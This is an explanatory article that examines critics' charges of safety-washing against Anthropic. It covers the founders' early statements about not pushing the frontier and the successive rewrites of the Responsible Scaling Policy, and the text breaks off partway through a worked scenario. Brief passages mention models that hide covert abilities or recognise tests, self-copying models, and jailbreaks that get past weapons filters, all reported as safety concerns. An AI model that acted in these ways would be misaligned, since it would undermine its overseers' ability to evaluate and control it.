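# Anthropic's Safety Brand and Its Commercial Conduct

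## What Anthropic says it stands for, and the charge against it

Anthropic is an AI company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer), and sells access to businesses, governments and individuals. Its main rivals are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google. Since its founding, Anthropic has presented itself as more careful than those rivals about the dangers of AI, and this reputation, its safety brand, attracted many of its early employees and allies. Critics say the company's conduct does not match its reputation, and some think it never did.

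Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. Several former employees told Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not get along.

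The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces the quarrel back to 2017. Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to other questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is only one side's recollection, but the complaint Anthropic's founders had against OpenAI was close to the one critics now make against Anthropic, that a company with a mission was letting competition determine its decisions.

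Anthropic has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It has about 5,300 employees. Nolan reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by late November. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

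### What the company promised

Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is the fullest early account of the company's purpose. The company expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, because more computing power was predictably producing more capable models. It also held that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. A system more competent than its makers might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and they would struggle to notice, as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress might also set off races in which companies or states deployed systems they could not trust.

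Anthropic took these beliefs as a reason to build such systems rather than stay away from them, arguing that safety research has to work with frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. It said that the worst dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model uses a written set of principles to criticise and correct its own answers. Anthropic also argued that researchers need to see how these methods hold up as models grow, and that if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. The company added that access to another company's model would not be enough, since much of the research requires training models in-house. Frontier models are expensive, so a research programme of this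 kind needs either very patient donors or a large business.

Anthropic said it faced a difficult trade-off. Research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. The company did not say how it would balance these risks in a given case, but it made two definite promises about the near future. It would publicly commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards, and it would let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The first promise led to the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that Anthropic first published in September 2023.

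A third commitment in the essay has had less attention outside the field. Anthropic described a range of possible worlds, from one in which existing techniques already make AI largely safe to one in which safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and nobody should build very advanced AI. In the last case, its job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. Since the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, the company said it should always act as if it might be in such a world unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. On paper this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic did not specify in the essay what evidence would be sufficient, which makes the commitment hard to enforce.

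Anthropic's stated purpose is written into its charter, which has legal force. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file with the US securities regulator before they sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who looked through the company's Delaware filings, found that the purpose in the 2021 charter ended with the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that every later version he saw, up to 2024, had the long-term wording.

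A takeover shows most clearly what this legal form changes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter in a story ABC News ran as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders would still have pushed them to sell. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the buyer's suitability as well as the price. But "balance" sets no order of priority, and experts told the AP that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Read literally, the company's stated purpose is also to develop advanced AI. The statement qualifies how the company should do so, but doesn't include the word "safety". A separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust,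 elects a majority of the board and is supposed to make sure that directors balance these interests honestly.

The last part of the company's self-description is the race to the top, which connects its business to its mission. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* defines it, in a list of company values, as a dynamic in which AI developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The idea is roughly that a careful company builds models good enough to sell widely, customers come to expect that level of reliability and security, and rivals who want those customers have to match it. The more the careful company sells, the more pressure it puts on other firms to improve. The company wrote that "the market agrees" with its view that safety is a shared responsibility. *Don’t rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a model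 proves untrustworthy, customers complain, the developer hurries out a fix, and its competitors then need one too. People disagree about how far this pressure extends beyond faults that customers notice. If the mechanism works, though, commercial success itself contributes to safety, and a critic cannot prove hypocrisy just by pointing to the company's revenue.

The company has not toned this down in public as it has grown. According to NPR, Dario Amodei said at the Nasdaq ceremony that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. He promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure.

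### Three versions of the charge

The bluntest accusation is that the safety talk was always marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to sell itself and is dropping it now that it is no longer profitable. Victor Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, called the ethical image an illusion that the stock listing would make harder to maintain. Other commentators are suspicious of the whole industry's warnings. Alexander, who thinks they are wrong, describes three motives they allege. Companies may talk about extinction to hype their products, since software clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. They may also want to distract from nearer harms such as plagiarism, or to secure rules that would leave the market to a few well-connected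 firms.

Alexander's best evidence against this is that Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. People with nothing to sell share the fear. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's founders invented the danger to promote a product. But a company can market a belief it sincerely holds, and this evidence does not show whether the founders have acted on theirs.

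Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic, in its filing for investors, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. This fits badly with the hype theory, because a company that warned of danger to raise its share price would be expected to do so in that filing. A cynic could reply that Anthropic emphasizes the danger when addressing recruits and legislators but plays it down for shareholders.

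Other critics accept that the founders were sincere but say that money and competition have since changed the company. Three former employees and two other people who know Anthropic told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day of the listing. Steven Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI and co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for the industry. He told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He did not say how many, and someone can think a company the most dangerous without thinking it insincere. His remarks are better evidence that Anthropic has lost allies in the safety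 community than of why it lost them.

Anthropic replied in general terms in the same article and did not address Adler's words. A spokesperson said the company had sought to create a race to the top, to show that it is possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and said "we remain true to our vision".

Sincerity may even contribute to the change. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argued that the company's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. People who are sure that the world is safer with them leading AI development will find a safety reason for most things that keep them in the lead. On this view, there is no moment of betrayal, and outsiders would learn very little by asking the founders whether they still believe in the mission.

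Khlaaf's third accusation does not depend on motive. She says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that present systems do, including chatbots' routine errors. The news report that the AI Now Institute reproduces adds that people have misused Claude for fraud, for attempts to write malware and, according to cybersecurity researchers, for stealing Mexican government data. The 2023 essay partly supports her. In it, Anthropic listed toxicity, bias, unreliability and dishonesty among the faults of existing models and described research on AI's effects on society. But it treated those faults partly as previews of what more advanced systems might do, and wrote that the systems of the time posed no "imminent concern".

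Each accusation implies a different pattern of conduct. If safety was only ever marketing, Anthropic should have dropped precautions whenever they cost real money, in its first years as much as now. If the company drifted, it should have kept its early promises at some expense and loosened later ones as more money was at stake. If its definition of safety was too narrow, it could keep every promise about catastrophe while its users still suffered harms that no promise covered.

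### Safety-washing, and four kinds of gap

The word that critics reach for is safety-washing. It comes from greenwashing, which Magali Delmas and Vanessa Burbano defined in a 2011 paper as the combination of poor environmental performance with favourable communication about it. Put safety for environment and the definition carries over: a company safety-washes if it presents itself as safe or careful while its performance on safety is poor. Both halves are necessary. A reckless company that makes no claims for itself is merely reckless. Intent is not part of the definition, so a company that had talked itself into its own virtue could be guilty of it too. (Some AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for passing off general improvements in a model as progress on safety.)

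The analogy with oil companies is weakest on measurement. Outsiders can check an oil company's advertisements against its emissions in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for the risk an AI company adds or removes. The debate about Anthropic has therefore mostly been about whether its actions match its words.

In a 2012 review, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two ways a formal policy can fail to serve its purpose. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as when a laboratory promises to test every model before release and then skips the tests. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy does little for its stated aim. For example, the laboratory runs every test and publishes the results, but the tests fail to measure the danger. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling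 was spreading because outside scrutiny makes policies harder to ignore, but outsiders cannot easily establish whether they work. Khlaaf's complaint about narrow definitions largely concerns means–ends decoupling.

Both ideas assume a fixed policy, but much of the dispute over Anthropic concerns promises that changed, or values that were never made into promises. So it helps to sort the alleged gaps between what the company says and what it does into four kinds.

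The simplest charge is a *commitment broken*, meaning that the company promised to do a particular thing and did something else while the promise was still in force. To establish this, a critic needs the wording of the promise, its date and the act that broke it. Most arguments are about the wording, especially where the promise was made in conversation.

A *commitment rewritten* is a promise the company changes before its conduct can breach it. The change may be an improvement. The new wording of the charter's purpose, for example, is not obviously weaker than the old. The important questions are whether the new text requires less of the company, whether the change came just as the old promise was about to become a burden, and how openly the company explained it. Outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that the company can revise at will, even if the company has never broken it.

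A charge of *conduct at odds with a stated value* involves no specific promise. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announces that the nonprofit had signed a public statement making such a charge. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that does the research leading to more capable AI) while warning that it could escape human control. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posts as So8res (2026), is unsure whether it is wrong to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than others. He is confident that anyone who does so must also "do everything in your power to change the circumstances", and he thinks Anthropic has not. Charges like these are the most open to dispute because values are vague and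 conflict with one another, so the company can nearly always name a value that its conduct did serve.

The last case is a *known risk accepted and disclosed*. NPR reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that there was "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate or that others would not get around them. Anthropic went on selling its models. It is hard to call that deception. Critics have to argue instead that the risk was too large to take, or that the wrong people bear it. Investors can read the warning and decide not to buy shares, but someone harmed by a failed safeguard may never have dealt with the company.

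## The early understanding that Anthropic would not push the frontier

In Anthropic's first years, many people in the AI safety community believed that it would keep up with the most capable models but would not release anything that advanced the frontier. Anthropic never published such a promise, but it is the subject of the longest-running complaint about the company. Anthropic now sells a model that an independent tester ranks first in the world. Whether this breaks a promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders said between 2021 and 2023, and much of the evidence is people's memories of private conversations.

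The dispute depends on the difference between training a model and releasing it. If a company trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house, its own researchers can study it. Once the company releases the model, rivals can see what is possible, their customers start to expect the same, and investors fund their efforts to catch up. People who feared an arms race therefore worried most about releases. In principle, a company could train models as good as anyone's, do its safety research on them, and let others be the first to release each new level of capability.

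### What Anthropic said in public

In a March 2022 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the host asked how the company's work fitted with the race to build larger models. Dario Amodei called it a balance. He said Anthropic needed large models to study, but it "shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models far bigger than other organisations', and it shouldn't stir up hype about the latest advances. It should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". He was describing how he thought the company ought to behave, mostly with regard to model size, and he promised nothing about releases, but few listeners would have guessed that Anthropic meant to have the best model on the market.

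In spring 2022, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and decided not to release it. In its March 2023 essay on AI safety, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead, as part of being "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It also said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

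The 2022 decision is the best evidence that the early restraint was real. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and created a huge market for chatbots, so Anthropic probably gave up an early lead by waiting. But even at its most cautious, Anthropic's published position left room for a release that moved the public frontier a little. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader noted that Anthropic seemed to have released Claude while it was still ahead of anything the public could use, and wondered whether the company was comparing it with rivals' unreleased models.

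### What people remember hearing

Private accounts go further. The same reader wrote in March 2023 that an Anthropic employee had recently said "something like" this: the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but "not at the actual front of the pack", so as not to speed up the race. This is a second-hand paraphrase, but the reader wrote it a year before the argument over Claude 3 could have influenced anyone's memory of the remark.

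The best-known account comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, Amodei gave him the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The person who reported this added that restraint was "definitely Anthropic's vibe around 2022" but "not a hard public commitment". Moskovitz's original remark has since been taken down and survives only in quotations.

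Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist well known in the field, described a late October 2022 conversation with Amodei in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion from March 2024. As he understood the policy, Anthropic would invest heavily in training models at or beyond the frontier and study them, but would give the public access only to "second-best models". It would wait for another company to raise the level of capability before catching up. Gwern thought Claude 1 and Claude 2 fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

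Anthropic's early releases fit the understanding that it would not push the frontier, but they would also fit a company that could not yet build anything better than GPT-4. Holding back is evidence of a company's intentions only when the company has a model it could release, and the first Claude is the only clear case of this visible from the outside.

Other recollections are weaker evidence. One forum member recalled an employee saying that Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind the frontier, but the employee later denied saying it. A critic of the company reported, without disclosing the source, that Nishad Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh is a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was also an early investor in Anthropic.

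Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the Claude 3 discussion that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before he joined, he never got the impression that it would not advance the state of the art. He described the strategy as "more amorphous than that", a plan to "think carefully about when to do releases" and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. His account contradicts the idea that Anthropic had a fixed rule of staying second-best, but Amodei could still have told investors that he did not expect to push the frontier.

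Anthropic seems to have told other investors something different. In a pitch deck leaked in 2023, it wrote that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". One participant in the Claude 3 discussion argued that if Amodei had told some people he hoped for an insurmountable lead and others he would avoid any meaningful lead, he had lied to one group.

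Gwern did not think they necessarily conflicted, because a company can be far ahead of newcomers without releasing the best model. He imagined a stable market with two leaders, with Anthropic in second place. If a newcomer spent $10 billion on a rival model, the leaders would cut their prices or release improvements they had been holding back, and nobody would then try to enter.

The critic doubted that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to release a substantially better product than its main competitor. Gwern replied with a thinly disguised description of OpenAI, which had raised far larger sums while telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". His reading is possible, but "anyone" in the pitch deck would then have to exclude OpenAI, the competitor investors would have thought of first.

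### Claude 3 and after

When Anthropic released Claude 3 on March 4, 2024, it wrote that it would continue to "push the boundaries of AI capabilities" while keeping its safety measures in step. It hypothesized that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. This was very different from Amodei's language in 2022. Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called the release "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its launch. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* also found, in a hands-on test, that the new models largely lived up to the company's claims.

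Claude 3's lead was smaller than the announcement suggested. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the largest version, Claude 3 Opus, scored 86.8%, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Participants in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* pointed out that Anthropic had mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was by then a year old. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. One participant collected the published figures and found that a GPT-4 Turbo model beat Opus on every test for which both had results, though GPT-4 Turbo had no result for a set of graduate-level science questions on which Opus did especially well. Another gave the models 267 word puzzles, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3.

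A critic in the discussion argued that if Claude 3 did not outperform its peers, Anthropic should not have said that it did, and if it did, the company had misled people by suggesting that it would not push the frontier. Others replied that Anthropic could match a year-old OpenAI model and still stay behind the frontier, since OpenAI would soon release something stronger. The benchmark figures gave them a reasonable case, because the assurance Moskovitz described, taken literally, ruled out only meaningful advances, and Claude 3 was at most a small one.

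That defence did not last. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that the model had nearly doubled its predecessor's score on a test of agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task over many steps. Anthropic later marketed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, as the best coding models in the world. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

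Anthropic's release record is good evidence that the company competes for first place and does not limit itself to releasing second-best models. It is much weaker evidence of how much Anthropic accelerated the race or how much extra danger this has caused, because rankings don't show how fast other companies would have moved if Anthropic had held back. OpenAI and Google had strong reasons to hurry in any case.

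### Whether anyone was misled

Critics mainly object that Anthropic benefited from the belief that it would not push the frontier. In the Claude 3 discussion, one critic argued that safety-minded engineers are more likely to join a company they think isn't racing, and that Anthropic must have known what people believed but never corrected them. The critic suspected, "perhaps cynically", that the vagueness was deliberate. Even a participant who thought Anthropic's public statements had been fairly clear agreed that it had benefited from this impression among effective altruists, who supplied much of its early money and staff.

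A few signs suggest that people acted on this understanding. One participant, asked about reports of sharing technical ideas with Anthropic, said they would probably stop sharing them for a while. The understanding also came up in a dispute on OpenAI's board. According to Gwern, Sam Altman's pretext for trying to remove Helen Toner as a director was a paper she had co-written, which mentioned in passing that Anthropic was not pushing the frontier as OpenAI was.

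The assurance probably mattered less to Anthropic's finances. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, has written that the founders would have had no trouble raising the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, though being able to point to investors who shared their concerns may have helped with early recruitment. If he is right, employees who gave up other work to join have the best claim to have been misled, but there is also the least public evidence about them.

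Anthropic's staff have mostly replied that the company never made such a promise. When a forum member raised Moskovitz's belief with several employees, some said that it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been something the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. That is a substantial concession, since it means Anthropic may once have had roughly the priorities that Moskovitz and Gwern described.

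A participant in the discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* had asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic apparently said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. That undercuts the outsiders who had defended the company by arguing that Claude 3 was nothing new.

Hubinger explained that the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had made the strategy more definite. Anthropic would write commitments designed to keep it from contributing to catastrophic risk, "and then scale and deploy only within the confines" of those commitments, which at that time included a written promise to pause if safety measures fell behind. The participant who had questioned Anthropic saw some sense in this. A second-best rule would let Anthropic match a rival's reckless release,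 whereas under the new policy Anthropic is supposed to decide based on the danger of the model itself, whatever anyone else has released.

A critic in the Claude 3 discussion accepted that the policy's wording allowed Anthropic to push the frontier, but said the same wording could equally describe a company scaling responsibly while staying at or behind the frontier. The critic argued that if the policy replaced an earlier intention, Anthropic should have said so.

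Other employees defend the overall strategy. One who joined in 2021 commented on a later critical essay that many of its factual claims were wrong, and that if they were true he would have resigned and spoken out years earlier. He said he was relying partly on information he could not share, so outsiders can check little of his account. Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models. That argument supports training and studying such models, as Anthropic did in 2022, but it does not explain why the company should also be first to sell them. To justify selling first, Anthropic has to rely on the cost of the research and on the race to the top.

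People can accept both arguments and still object to how the company behaved. One safety researcher thinks it was probably good for the world that Anthropic pushed the frontier, but has also written that its leaders were either dishonest about whether they would do so or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

### What an unwritten assurance is worth

This gap is best classed, among the four kinds, as conduct at odds with a stated value. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, and the company wrote that it did not want to advance the rate of progress. Its later releases are hard to reconcile with either statement. The case for a broken commitment is weaker, because nobody has produced the wording of a promise and people remember different versions. Moskovitz's version allowed small advances, and Gwern's allowed only second-best releases. In a third, an employee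 reportedly named a lag of at least 18 months, but that employee denied the remark. Even if only Moskovitz's version is considered, a promise might have been broken in 2024, in 2025 or not at all, depending on what "meaningfully" meant.

Anthropic's leaders probably did talk of holding back in 2022 and early 2023. Moskovitz and Gwern each spoke to Amodei and formed similar impressions, though Gwern published his account only after hearing Moskovitz's, so the two are not fully independent. The note from March 2023 also suggests that at least one employee was describing the strategy in much the same way before the dispute began. This evidence does not show whether Amodei was insincere. He may have meant it and changed his mind after ChatGPT, as one participant in the Claude 3 discussion supposed, or his listeners may have mistaken a present intention for a lasting rule.

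One contributor to the discussion of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested reading any AI company's assurance as a statement of what it currently expects to do "unless it's hard or costly", except where a court or regulator could enforce it. That is sound advice for investors and job candidates, but it does not excuse the company. Amodei said in the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute that it was important to give investors, employees and the outside world correct expectations and then deliver on them, "so no one is surprised by what you're doing". Critics asked Anthropic to clarify its position when Claude 3 came out, and three months later commenters on the same forum were still complaining that it had not.

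## How the promise to pause left the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's staff often answered complaints about its frontier releases by pointing to a firmer promise in its published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company had promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic removed that promise on February 24, 2026. Sixteen months earlier, it had used a footnote to make the promise easier to escape.

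### How the original policy worked

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. Chatbots of the time could do only limited damage, but Anthropic expected later models to be more dangerous and did not know how soon. It therefore committed to having particular safeguards in place if a model showed a particular dangerous ability.

Anthropic called the abilities that triggered new safeguards capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The matching safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name adapted from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They included measures against misuse, such as filters that block requests about weapons, and measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief with the weights can run the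 model without filters. ASL-2 was the standard for the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet say what such models would need.

The pause followed from this structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe, unless the company had safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Because the commitment covered training as well as deployment, Anthropic could not satisfy it by building a dangerous model and keeping it in-house.

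The first version had one exception, which was too narrow to cover ordinary commercial competition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, quotes a clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The clause gave the example of a situation in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and in which AI could help to stop it.

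In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the original policy would get its own teams to build safeguards faster by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. It knew that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards, such as protection against attacks by states, but it hoped that governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

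### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and disclosed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. The lapses were small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, but they still broke its commitments.

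Version 2.0, dated October 15, 2024, relaxed several of these rules. Anthropic now had to run its full tests every six months instead of every three. It dropped the fixed safety margin and a rule about how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. It also replaced detailed lists of safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve, and downgraded the threshold for models that can survive and copy themselves on their own to a "checkpoint" for further study. Anthropic tightened the policy in other ways. It added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and it now had to argue that a model was safely below each threshold instead of only running tests specified in advance.

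SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after this revision. It objected to the move from precise commitments towards qualitative ones. Anthropic had a fair reply, since a precise test can still be wrong, and it had found that its best tests quickly went out of date. But it is far easier for outsiders to check whether a company ran a specified test than whether it made a good argument.

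The change that mattered most for the pause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic widened the emergency exception to cover any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would put significant effort into making the case to the US government for regulation. The exception, which had covered a reckless actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe, now extended to a competitor that was less careful than Anthropic. The company had always expected to have such competitors. A week after the change, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

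Version 2.1 followed on March 31, 2025, about five weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

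In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. The promise was meant to ensure that the company always knew which signs of danger to look for next. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and said it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. It recorded the removal in the policy's changelog, but its public updates page called the revision minor and mentioned only the new commitment.

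Anthropic published version 2.2 on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard did not require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick for getting past the filters) was more likely to lead to that than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but because Anthropic lowered the standard about a week before it had to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the old one.

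### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a complete rewrite. It took effect in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum in a separate dispute over military uses of Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out on February 5 and Sonnet 4.6 on February 17.

The new text has a table with two columns of safeguards for each threshold. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Most of the demanding safeguards are in the second column. For example, if a model could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make new biological weapons, Anthropic says it will apply ASL-3 protections more widely and share its findings with policymakers. It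 recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop most thefts by states, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. This was the ASL-4 security standard under the old policy, and Anthropic had promised to meet it whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic added two kinds of document in place of the pause. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company calls the goals "not hard commitments", though it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it is failing to reach it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that one of these non-binding goals, set for January 1, 2027, was complete by October 6, 2026. Anthropic had built an automated system to find ways past its own biological weapons filters, and compared the system's results with those of outsiders who had been offered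 rewards for doing the same.

The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It must cover released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents a series of linked claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report also lists ways the case might fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Critics can dispute specific claims in such an argument, which they could not do with a bare assurance of safety.

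The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

Anthropic guarantees an outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the new AI research threshold, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board and trustees decide whether both conditions hold. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and they are allowed to publish criticisms.

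What remains of the pause is in Appendix A, on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must wait until it does, unless it loses its lead.
- It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match their precautions before going ahead.

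In a further clause, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at similar cost, but no delay.

Neither promise to delay therefore applies if Anthropic cannot tell how far behind its rivals are, or how careful they are, and it concedes in Appendix A that it will often lack this information. The appendix thus puts the burden of proof on the case for waiting, whereas Anthropic's 2023 essay on safety said the company should act as if the danger might be unmanageable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

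### One case under three versions

Suppose a new model crosses a dangerous threshold, the safeguards it needs will not be ready for six months, and a rival will have a comparable model within weeks.

Under version 1.0, Anthropic has to stop for six months. It cannot release the model or train a more dangerous one, and the rival's progress does not justify an exception unless the rival is threatening an imminent global catastrophe.

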